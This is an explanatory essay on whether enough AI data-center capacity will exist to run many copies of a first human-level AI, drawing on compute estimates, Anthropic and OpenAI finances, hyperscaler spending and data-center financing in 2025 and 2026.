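# Data-center investment ahead of human-level AI: will the capacity to run it already exist?

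## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

Human-level AI means an AI system that can do the cognitive work of a human professional across most occupations. Nobody has built one yet, but companies are already spending heavily on AI chips and the data centers that house them. This spending was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who uses it. Today's customers use this hardware for chatbots, software writing and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds. When a developer finishes the first human-level model, will there already be enough machines to run it, or will years of building follow?

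The answer matters because it affects how much human-level AI could change the world at first. *Counting AGIs*, by Stewart Hunter and Taylor, describes the two extremes for AGI (artificial general intelligence), its term for roughly the same kind of system. If each copy takes a lot of computing power to run, the developer can run only a few, and the world just after the breakthrough looks almost the same as it did just before. If each copy takes little, there could be hundreds of millions of them. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be equivalent to nearly three-quarters of the full-time US workforce in 2024.

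### Training a model and running it

A large AI model consists of a great many numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training finds good values for them. Computers feed the model examples, compare its output with the desired one and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that this final training run follows a long series of experiments and unreleased models, which also use computing power. But the developer pays for all of it only once per model.

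Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or do work. Serving twice as many users takes roughly twice as many chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) breaks the process into two stages. The chips first read the whole request in one go, which takes so much arithmetic that arithmetic speed is the limit. They then write the reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. They have to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token, so this stage is limited by how fast data can move between memory and processor.

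Operators reduce the fetching needed per request by processing many requests together, so that one pass through the weights serves the whole batch. In an idealized calculation for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with about a trillion weights, Epoch AI found that a cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips produced more text with each added user until it was serving about 870 at once. So if an AI worker means the amount of AI output that matches one full-time human on the tasks in question, each AI worker uses a share of the time of a large group of chips rather than a machine of its own.

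The same chip can do both training and inference because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. For years Google used its own AI chips, called TPUs, for both. In April 2026 it announced separate versions for the two jobs, as Quartz (2026) reported. The two jobs had come to need different hardware. Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* lists raw computing power and scale for training, and quick responses and more memory for inference. A chip built for training can presumably still run a finished model, at a higher cost per answer. The machines that trained the first human-level AI come free when training ends, so its developer will already have some capacity to run it.

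### What a data center holds, and how to count it

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers, plus the equipment that powers and cools them. The chips sit in cabinets called racks. Nvidia's standard rack of 72 chips is a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans can't remove that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers outside then release the heat into the air. Electricity comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, with diesel generators as backup.

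Large data centers take time to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that serves OpenAI, at about $32 billion and the construction time at about two years. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 site faster, in 122 days. Even at that speed, anyone who lacked a large data center when human-level AI arrived would have to wait months for one.

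Analysts count this capacity in chips or in electric power. Chips differ, so counting them takes a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent: the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by the peak number of 8-bit operations (simple arithmetic on low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform per second:

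H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of an H100)

Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents are calculated from chip specification sheets, and Epoch AI calls them an imperfect proxy. They leave out how fast a chip can move data to and from memory, which affects how fast it can write a reply, especially when requests are long. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips could write about 20 billion tokens per second if each request were 8,000 tokens long, but only about 500 million if each were 128,000 tokens long. The number of H100-equivalents is the same in both cases, but the output differs by a factor of 40. H100-equivalents are therefore a decent guide to how much hardware exists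 but a much poorer one to how much work it will do.

Power is the other measure, and it suits buildings better than chips because a site's power supply limits what anyone can install there. One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts; the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. People quote several different kinds of gigawatt. IT power covers the computing equipment only. Facility power adds cooling and other overheads, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates it by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everybody else. The largest site it tracked in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 1.2 gigawatts for the whole facility. Some tallies use the rated power of the chips alone, which is about half of what the site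 draws, so two honest estimates of the same project can differ by a factor of two.

The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt also rises over time, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of the data centers it rents, and Epoch AI converted the figures into chips. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts and about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is an increase from about 500,000 per gigawatt to about 900,000 in two years. A data center announced today and switched on in 2028 will probably have more computing power per gigawatt than one running now.

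### Forecasts of the first human-level AI

Most quantitative forecasts of human-level AI have focused on training. Threshold-based models estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then predict the year when developers will be able to afford that much.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate what training might require. The resulting forecast centered on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report correctly predicted that models would keep improving as developers scaled them up, but its date no longer seems plausible.

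Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's estimates of the training requirement and added a feedback effect, in which AI that automates part of the economy, including AI research, speeds up the arrival of better AI. This brought the median year forward to 2043. Davidson focused mainly on the interval between AI that could take over 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could take over all of them, which had a median of about three years in the simulations.

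Even if a forecast of this kind gives exactly the right threshold date, the date on which the first human-level AI exists, it leaves open when such AI will be widely used. Reaching the threshold takes a quantity of computation that one developer has to assemble once, over a few months. Wide use needs computation every day, in proportion to the number of AI workers. The size of the training run doesn't determine how much computation each worker needs, because a very large run can produce a model that takes little computation to run, and a modest one can produce a model that has to reason at enormous length before it gets anything right.

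In Davidson's terms, AI can "readily perform" a task when it is capable enough, and can "readily automate" it only when there are also enough copies running to replace everyone who does that task now. Davidson's simulation tracked the chips available for running AI, and they were rarely the bottleneck. This is some evidence that there will be enough capacity, but it rests on guesses from 2023 about how much computing power a human-level system would need. Davidson also lists as a limitation that the framework ignores the delay between developing an AI and deploying it.

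The subject here is the deployment lag, the time from the threshold date until enough capacity exists to run a stated number of AI workers. The lag could be zero for a million workers and several years for a hundred million, so people who disagree about "the" lag may have different numbers in mind.

### The basic relation

The number of AI workers that the world could run at a given moment is

W = uK / c

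K is the fleet, meaning all AI chips installed and running, whoever owns them, measured in H100-equivalents. Chips that have been sold but aren't running don't count. At the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The usable share, u, is the fraction of the fleet that could switch to a new model within months. The last quantity, c, is the number of H100-equivalents that one AI worker uses, averaged around the clock. If a model needs three H100s for eight hours to do a person's daily work, c is 1, because three such workers can take turns on the same three chips.

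Stewart Hunter and Taylor use a shorter form of the same relation, dividing the available computing power by the amount each AGI needs. Splitting "available" into u and K is useful because the developer of the first human-level AI will own or rent only part of the world's chips, and how fast it could get the rest depends more on contracts and prices than on engineering.

For example, if the fleet is 10 million H100-equivalents, the usable share is 20%, and c is 2 H100-equivalents per AI worker, then 2 million H100-equivalents are available and can support 1 million AI workers. Supporting 10 million workers would take a fleet ten times larger. If the fleet triples every year, as it did in 2025, the lag is a little over two years. If c is 0.2 instead and nothing else changes, the original fleet can support 10 million workers with no lag.

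Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents could support about 7 million AI workers if one compares how much text models and people process, or about 100,000 if one assumes that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain. These estimates put c, the number of H100-equivalents per worker, at about 0.07 and 5, and nobody can yet rule out either value.

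The evidence has to distinguish between two possible answers. Demand for earlier, weaker models may already have led to a fleet big enough for large numbers of AI workers to start within months of the threshold date. Or the first human-level AI may be scarce and expensive for years, because each worker needs so much hardware, or so little of the fleet is free, that only new construction can meet the demand.

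Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that AI services process was growing about tenfold. Such fast growth in demand gives companies a reason to keep building, which raises K. But it also means that the chips would already be in use when a new model arrived, and its users would have to outbid the existing ones. The tenfold figure probably overstates the pressure, because it counts tokens from large models together with tokens from small ones that cost far less to run.

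### Hardware and the other causes of delay

Even with unlimited chips, human-level AI would not be used everywhere immediately. Regulators might forbid its use in medicine or law, or take years to approve it. Firms would have to reorganize work around it, and many would be slow to do so. Davidson's definitions leave out most of these delays. AI can "readily perform" a task if the necessary changes would pay for themselves and a firm that made them a priority could finish within a year. It can "readily automate" the task if there are also enough copies to do the work. The question here concerns only the delay in running enough copies, which depends on hardware.

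The price of renting AI chips helps distinguish the two kinds of delay. It falls when rules and habits hold back adoption, because chips sit idle, and rises when hardware is short. In the first months of 2026, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30%. Epoch AI thought the most likely cause was Anthropic and OpenAI buying all the capacity they could get.

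## Why capacity is ordered before the model exists, and who pays for it

A company that wants more AI chips running in 2028 has to commit to them in 2026 or 2027, because someone must first secure a site with enough electricity, construct the buildings, and buy and install the chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says it takes a year or two from reserving a data center to using it. Some deals are made further ahead. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta has agreed to fund a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Texas and Louisiana, and will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029.

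Each order is therefore a forecast of what customers will pay, one to three years later, for AI models that nobody has trained yet. So the capacity that exists when human-level AI arrives will reflect what companies and their lenders believed a year or two earlier. If they doubted that human-level AI was close, or thought it was close but couldn't afford to build for it, much of the building will start only after it arrives.

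### The cost of being a year early

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power, and Amodei explained how the company decides what to order. Amodei had a hunch that "a country of geniuses in a data center", which is more capable than human-level AI as defined here, would exist by 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two.

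Amodei answered that Anthropic's annualized revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) had grown about tenfold a year, from about $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024 and nearly $10 billion at the end of 2025. Another year at that pace would bring it to $100 billion, and a second year, ending in December 2027, to $1 trillion. Because of the lead time, Anthropic had to decide early in 2026 how much compute it wanted for 2027. A company that trusted the trend would order $1 trillion of compute a year and owe $5 trillion over the five-year commitment Amodei assumed.

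If revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it reaches $250 billion at the end of 2027, and the company still owes $1 trillion for the capacity it ordered. If tenfold growth comes a year late, revenue is $100 billion. Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the company. Ordering too little does much less damage, because the company loses sales but survives. Amodei therefore chose an order in the hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to serve quite strong growth but not another two years of tenfold growth.

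The example is extreme because the company spends all its expected revenue on compute. A company that expected $1 trillion in revenue and ordered $667 billion of compute could fall short by a third before it made a loss. But an ordinary safety margin can't cover a one-year delay when revenue is growing tenfold a year. The company would have $100 billion to pay a $667 billion bill, and it would still fail.

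Patel objected that a firm that really expected a country of geniuses shouldn't worry about customers. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the lab could put them to work on AI research. On this view $5 trillion would be a bargain. Amodei doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would bring much more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending the trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He added that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of compute from mid-2027, and that a buyer would be ruined if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead.

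When Patel pressed the point, Amodei gave figures for the whole industry rather than for Anthropic. He said it was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, which would make 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, about 100 in 2028 and about 300 in 2029. At around $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year in 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029. On these figures, the industry is already heading for about the amount that Patel thought a believer should want.

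Amodei is uncertain both about when human-level AI will exist and about how soon it will earn money. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes his guess that trillions in revenue might follow the breakthrough by one or two years, or conceivably five. Patel's objection addresses only the second uncertainty. A lab that can employ its own AI needn't wait for hospitals and banks to reorganize, although it still has to pay its suppliers in cash every month. The first uncertainty still limits orders, because a company that gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving by a certain date, and faces ruin if it doesn't, will order much less capacity for that date than it will want if the AI does arrive.

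### When the forecast is wrong

Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of an AI company's finances. The company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion of revenue, and half to train its next models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The company fixes the total in advance, but customer demand determines the split. The other two rows in this table apply Amodei's ratio of three dollars of revenue per dollar of serving compute to weaker and stronger demand.

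| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | −$40 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | +$140 billion |

If demand is weak, the company loses money but has plenty of chips for research, while strong demand brings a large profit but leaves few chips to develop its next model. On this account, profit is mostly a sign that the company ordered too few chips. Patel asked why a lab that expected fast progress wouldn't devote more than half its compute to research. Amodei answered that returns diminish, that going from 50% to 70% gives the researchers only 1.4 times as much compute, and that the same $20 billion might do more good serving customers or hiring engineers.

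In this model, the size of a company's order also affects the deployment lag. A company that ordered too much capacity will have a large block of research chips on the threshold date that it could move to serving the new AI model, while one that ordered too little will already have given those chips to customers.

Both errors seem to have occurred in 2026. Anthropic ordered too little capacity. Its annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. Parekh, in *AI*, quoted a New York Times article in which Amodei said the company could grow 80-fold that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in April. Anthropic later rented capacity from SpaceX, which now owns the rival developer xAI.

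Anthropic's finances moved as the simplified model predicts. The company lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025 (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, according to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Growth then slowed in the third quarter.

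OpenAI's case looks more like the top row of the table. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). But its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections, and its annualized revenue at the end of November was no higher than two months before (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, well above forecasts, and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). Its quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*, 2026). OpenAI probably chose part of its loss, since it would spend heavily on research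 even if its sales forecasts were perfect.

### What a planner with perfect foresight would buy

Amodei is cautious because nobody knows the date. An economic model can show how much someone who knew it would invest. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) describes such a model. In it, investment pays for chips, data centers and chip factories, and for research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Developers use the resulting compute to train and run AI that can do a growing share of the economy's tasks. AI workers add to the world's output, and part of the extra output goes back into investment.

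An imaginary planner chooses each year's investment to maximize the value of everyone's future consumption. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute each further step of automation will take. The planner puts more than 10% of world output into compute, about 50 times the real level at the time, years before AI produces much of value. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the best investment for 2025 alone at $25 trillion. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that could do all their work a little sooner justifies a very large investment.

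Real investors spent nothing like $25 trillion in 2025. They might have doubted that full automation was possible, and the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), includes an option for such doubts. The user replaces the single curve that relates compute to the share of tasks AI can do with several curves. They coincide at first, and then all but one flatten out before reaching full automation. The planner assigns a probability to each and picks the investment plan x with the highest expected value:

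expected value of x = p₁ × U(x, f₁) + p₂ × U(x, f₂) + …

Here U(x, f₁) is the value of plan x if the first curve is correct, and p₁ is the probability that it is. As developers train bigger models, the planner sees how many tasks AI can do, discards any curve that no longer fits, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Potlogea and Ho gave the planner two equally likely curves, one on which AI never does more than 30% of tasks and one on which it eventually does all of them. The planner can't tell which curve is right until AI passes 30%. Until then it invests less, because there is a 50% chance that many of the early chips would earn little. They combined this uncertainty with a second option, under which developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and first-year investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The research option alone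 barely changed the figure, so uncertainty about automation accounts for most of the fall.

Fifteen percent of world output is still about 20 times what the largest cloud companies are spending in 2026, so doubts of this kind can't be the main explanation. I think the more important difference is that GATE doesn't model bankruptcy.

GATE's planner has no creditors, and if automation takes a year longer than hoped, everybody consumes somewhat less for a year. The planner also counts the benefits to everyone, while an AI company earns only what its customers pay. GATE therefore gives an idea of how much early investment might be worth to the world, and Amodei's arithmetic suggests why companies order so much less.

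GATE's exact numbers deserve little trust. Under the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic and attributes partly to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every task. The documentation presents the results as consequences of the chosen assumptions, not as Epoch AI's forecasts. The technical paper lists further limits that matter for data centers. GATE has no competing firms, prices or interest rates. Building faster costs more, but the model has no explicit limits on electricity or chip manufacturing. Because one curve must reach full automation and that curve is always the true one, a user can't simulate a world in which people who doubt full automation are right.

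The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and praised its treatment of hardware and software. A better chip design helps only the chips that people buy afterwards, while a better algorithm gets more out of every chip already installed. Golub's main criticism was that the paper uses a single fixed number for how well AI and human workers complement each other, when this will probably change as AI improves. Golub also said companies may invest more than the planner would, because if the winner takes most of the market, each firm has a reason to overspend early in the hope of monopoly profits later.

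Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on the paper, thought its results were too conservative. Greenblatt said GATE makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people, including AI that could speed up the building of chip factories. If Greenblatt is right, ordering capacity early matters less, because the new AI would help make up any shortfall.

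### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) collects figures for the two companies' power capacity and cloud spending, and Amodei gave the revenue growth figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: power at year-end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
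| OpenAI: cloud spending in the year | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Anthropic: power at year-end | – | – | about 1.4 GW |
| Anthropic: cloud spending in the year | – | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Anthropic: annualized revenue at year-end | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $9–10 billion |

OpenAI's capacity tripled in each of the two years. The 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic is less certain because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. It would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power for 42% of OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that the Google and Amazon chips it rents may be cheaper than Nvidia's. Amazon's New Carlisle site alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which supports a large figure for Anthropic.

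Most of Anthropic's revenue growth in 2025 came late in the year, so its revenue for the full year was about $4.5 billion. It spent about $1.50 on cloud computing for every dollar of revenue, and its investors paid the difference. They have since supplied much more. Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised, of which $131 billion was still on hand.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend far more. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compared OpenAI's investor presentations and found that its compute plan grew by more than 40% between February and July 2026. Estimates of what Anthropic owes differ, presumably because people count different contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put its commitments at $441 billion, Almazora put its compute bill at $518 billion, and Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's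 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that Anthropic must pay for the compute even though its customers can leave at any time, a mismatch Amodei had worried about in February.

### What the hyperscalers spend

Data-center owners pay most of the upfront cost. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, which implies about $114 billion then, and equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which was about $250 billion. Their spending guidance for 2026 rose during the year, then slipped slightly in October.

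| | Spent in Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

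Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and much of the rest presumably went to its shopping and delivery business. The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

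Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48%, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. But the shortage may be easing. About five weeks later, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

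The hyperscalers have so far paid mostly out of their own profits, and that is becoming harder. The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months, meaning the cash they generate minus their capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google's shortfall of $9.1 billion included a European fine and the cost of stocking AI chips for sale, so construction explains only part of it. Investors reacted, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value the day after it reported its results.

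At the end of September, Google also had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations such as leases that hadn't started. Together they equal more than five years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, though they also cover energy and chips that Google will sell to others. Commitments like these make the fleet of 2027 and 2028 easier to predict, since a company can't drop them as easily as it can change its guidance.

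### Who lends the money

AI companies can't pay for a trillion dollars of hardware from their own sales, and hyperscalers have less spare cash than they did. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examines whether lenders will cover the gap, using Anthropic as a case study. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, and lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

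The largest piece, $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for this deal, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It repays the lenders out of Anthropic's rent, and if the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the chips. The lenders provide the money in about 16 installments as the machines arrive, so the company never owes much more than the delivered hardware can secure.

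Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion in losses. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, and its lenders are repaid last. They charge 8.5% interest, while lenders of the largest guaranteed portion charge 5.75%. The 2.75-point difference is roughly the extra interest investors want for relying on Anthropic's own promise to pay, though part of it compensates them for being repaid last.

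The buildings follow a similar pattern. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the finished buildings and lease the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, a high rate for a loan partly backed by Google. Epoch AI thinks the rate also reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

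Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. Anthropic's financing is good evidence for this because lenders committed much of the money when the company was still small. But it is one company, and its revenue then grew fivefold, so nobody has seen what happens to these deals when a tenant can't pay. The guarantees also come from suppliers that depend on demand for AI. If that demand fell sharply, Broadcom would lose chip sales just when it had to cover Anthropic's debt.

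This financing would also be hard to scale up. Broadcom and the lenders Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the start of a program for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the program would cost up to about $690 billion, and guarantees in the same proportion would come to about $600 billion. One supplier seems unlikely to promise that much, so lenders would have to accept more unguaranteed debt, at an interest rate nearer 8.5%.

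Money is already the main bottleneck for smaller cloud companies, ahead of chips, according to The Information's report on a panel with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at up to $50 billion. If data center demand reached 156 gigawatts by 2030, as the consulting firm McKinsey projects, the total cost could approach $7 trillion. A developer backed by Google or Broadcom can borrow at reasonable rates, but one without such a backer may not be able to.

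### How much of the spending is a bet on later models

Anyone can make a rough estimate of how much of a company's spending its present customers justify. It takes the company's revenue, the cost of the compute it has ordered, and the share of each dollar of revenue that goes on serving customers:

share justified by present demand = (yearly revenue × serving cost per dollar of revenue) ÷ yearly cost of compute

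In Amodei's simplified model, serving costs about 33 cents per dollar of revenue. The gross margins of 40% to 80% that Epoch AI considered for Anthropic would imply a serving cost of 20 to 60 cents.

In 2025 Anthropic earned $4.5 billion and spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing. At 33 cents per dollar of revenue, serving customers took about $1.5 billion, or 22%, of the cloud spending, with a range of 13% to 40%. The rest went to research, which is a bet on later models. Epoch AI likewise says that research and training took most of Anthropic's compute spending that year.

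The same calculation for Anthropic's orders gives a lower share. If its commitments are $800 billion, spread evenly over five years as in Amodei's example, they cost $160 billion a year. Serving customers at the May 2026 revenue level of $47 billion a year takes about $16 billion of compute, so present demand justifies about 10% of the order. If the commitments are $441 billion, the share is about 18%. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow to about 3.4 times its May level to cover the larger bill, and about fivefold to reach the comfortable position in Amodei's model, where half the compute is free for research. Revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026 but hasn't kept up that pace since.

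The estimate for hyperscalers is cruder because they sell many things besides AI. Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment that last about six years, and the rest to data centers that last between seven and 40. If the same split and equipment lifespan applied to all $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026, and the buildings lasted 20 years, that year's purchases would depreciate by about $92 billion a year, not counting electricity and interest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue is around $100 billion, and it already has to pay for chips bought in earlier years.

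When Anthropic signs a five-year contract with a cloud company, the cloud company can truthfully report firm demand. But adding that contract to Anthropic's own sales would count the same customers twice, and treating it as present demand would hide the bet on future sales. The estimate has to start from the people and firms that ultimately use the AI and pay for it.

As the companies describe it, the spending that present customers don't justify is a bet on better and cheaper versions of the AI they already sell, not necessarily on human-level AI. Amazon bases its plans on cloud revenue growing by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta says its Muse models are expensive to run, and counts on making them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Fitzgerald, who tallies how often the companies mention superintelligence, recorded no mentions by Amazon or Google in October. If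 the companies' bet pays off, the chips will exist on the threshold date, but paying customers will already be using many of them.

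## Counting the capacity that is running

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate their number from chipmakers' revenue, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-center computing hardware every quarter, and its executives usually tell investors roughly how much came from each generation of chips. Epoch AI divides each generation's revenue by an estimated price per chip. For the GB200, an early version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, it uses $33,000 to $42,000, so $10 billion of revenue means about 240,000 to 300,000 chips.

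In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells through October, not counting China. Epoch AI's method estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, perhaps because it assumed too high a price, so its estimate of the world total may be slightly low as well.

Other chipmakers disclose less. Google doesn't say how many TPUs it buys, but Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their manufacture, reports its revenue from AI chips. Epoch AI estimates Google's share of that revenue and divides it by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, Epoch AI uses a sales figure from Amazon and the size of Amazon's biggest data centers, and for Huawei it uses other analysts' numbers. It is least confident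 about Amazon. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents can change the count a lot. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists about 274,000 H20s, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, but they count as only 41,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI leaves out smaller chip designers and most chips sold before 2022. It also doesn't subtract chips that their owners have scrapped, although a chip probably lasts only three to six years. Counting scrapped chips has made little difference so far because sales have grown so fast. The chips in the table from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If their owners had scrapped all of them, the total at the end of 2025 would have been about 8% lower.

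### How many are switched on

A chip can be sold months before it is used. Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, which still has to build them into servers that then have to be installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, though by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Epoch AI therefore counts only chips sold at least one or two quarters earlier as running. The estimate that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025 is based on a one-quarter lag. With a two-quarter lag, the estimate would be 12 million.

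Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026, presumably because it didn't yet include the last quarter of 2025. Total capacity seemed to be growing about 3.3-fold a year at the time, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026).

Growth now looks slower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The 2.5 figure covers only new sales, while the 3.3 figure covers all chips sold. But if new sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too, so 2.5 is probably the better guide to the next few years. If the fleet were ten times too small on the threshold date, catching up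 would take about 1.9 years at 3.3-fold annual growth and 2.5 years at 2.5-fold.

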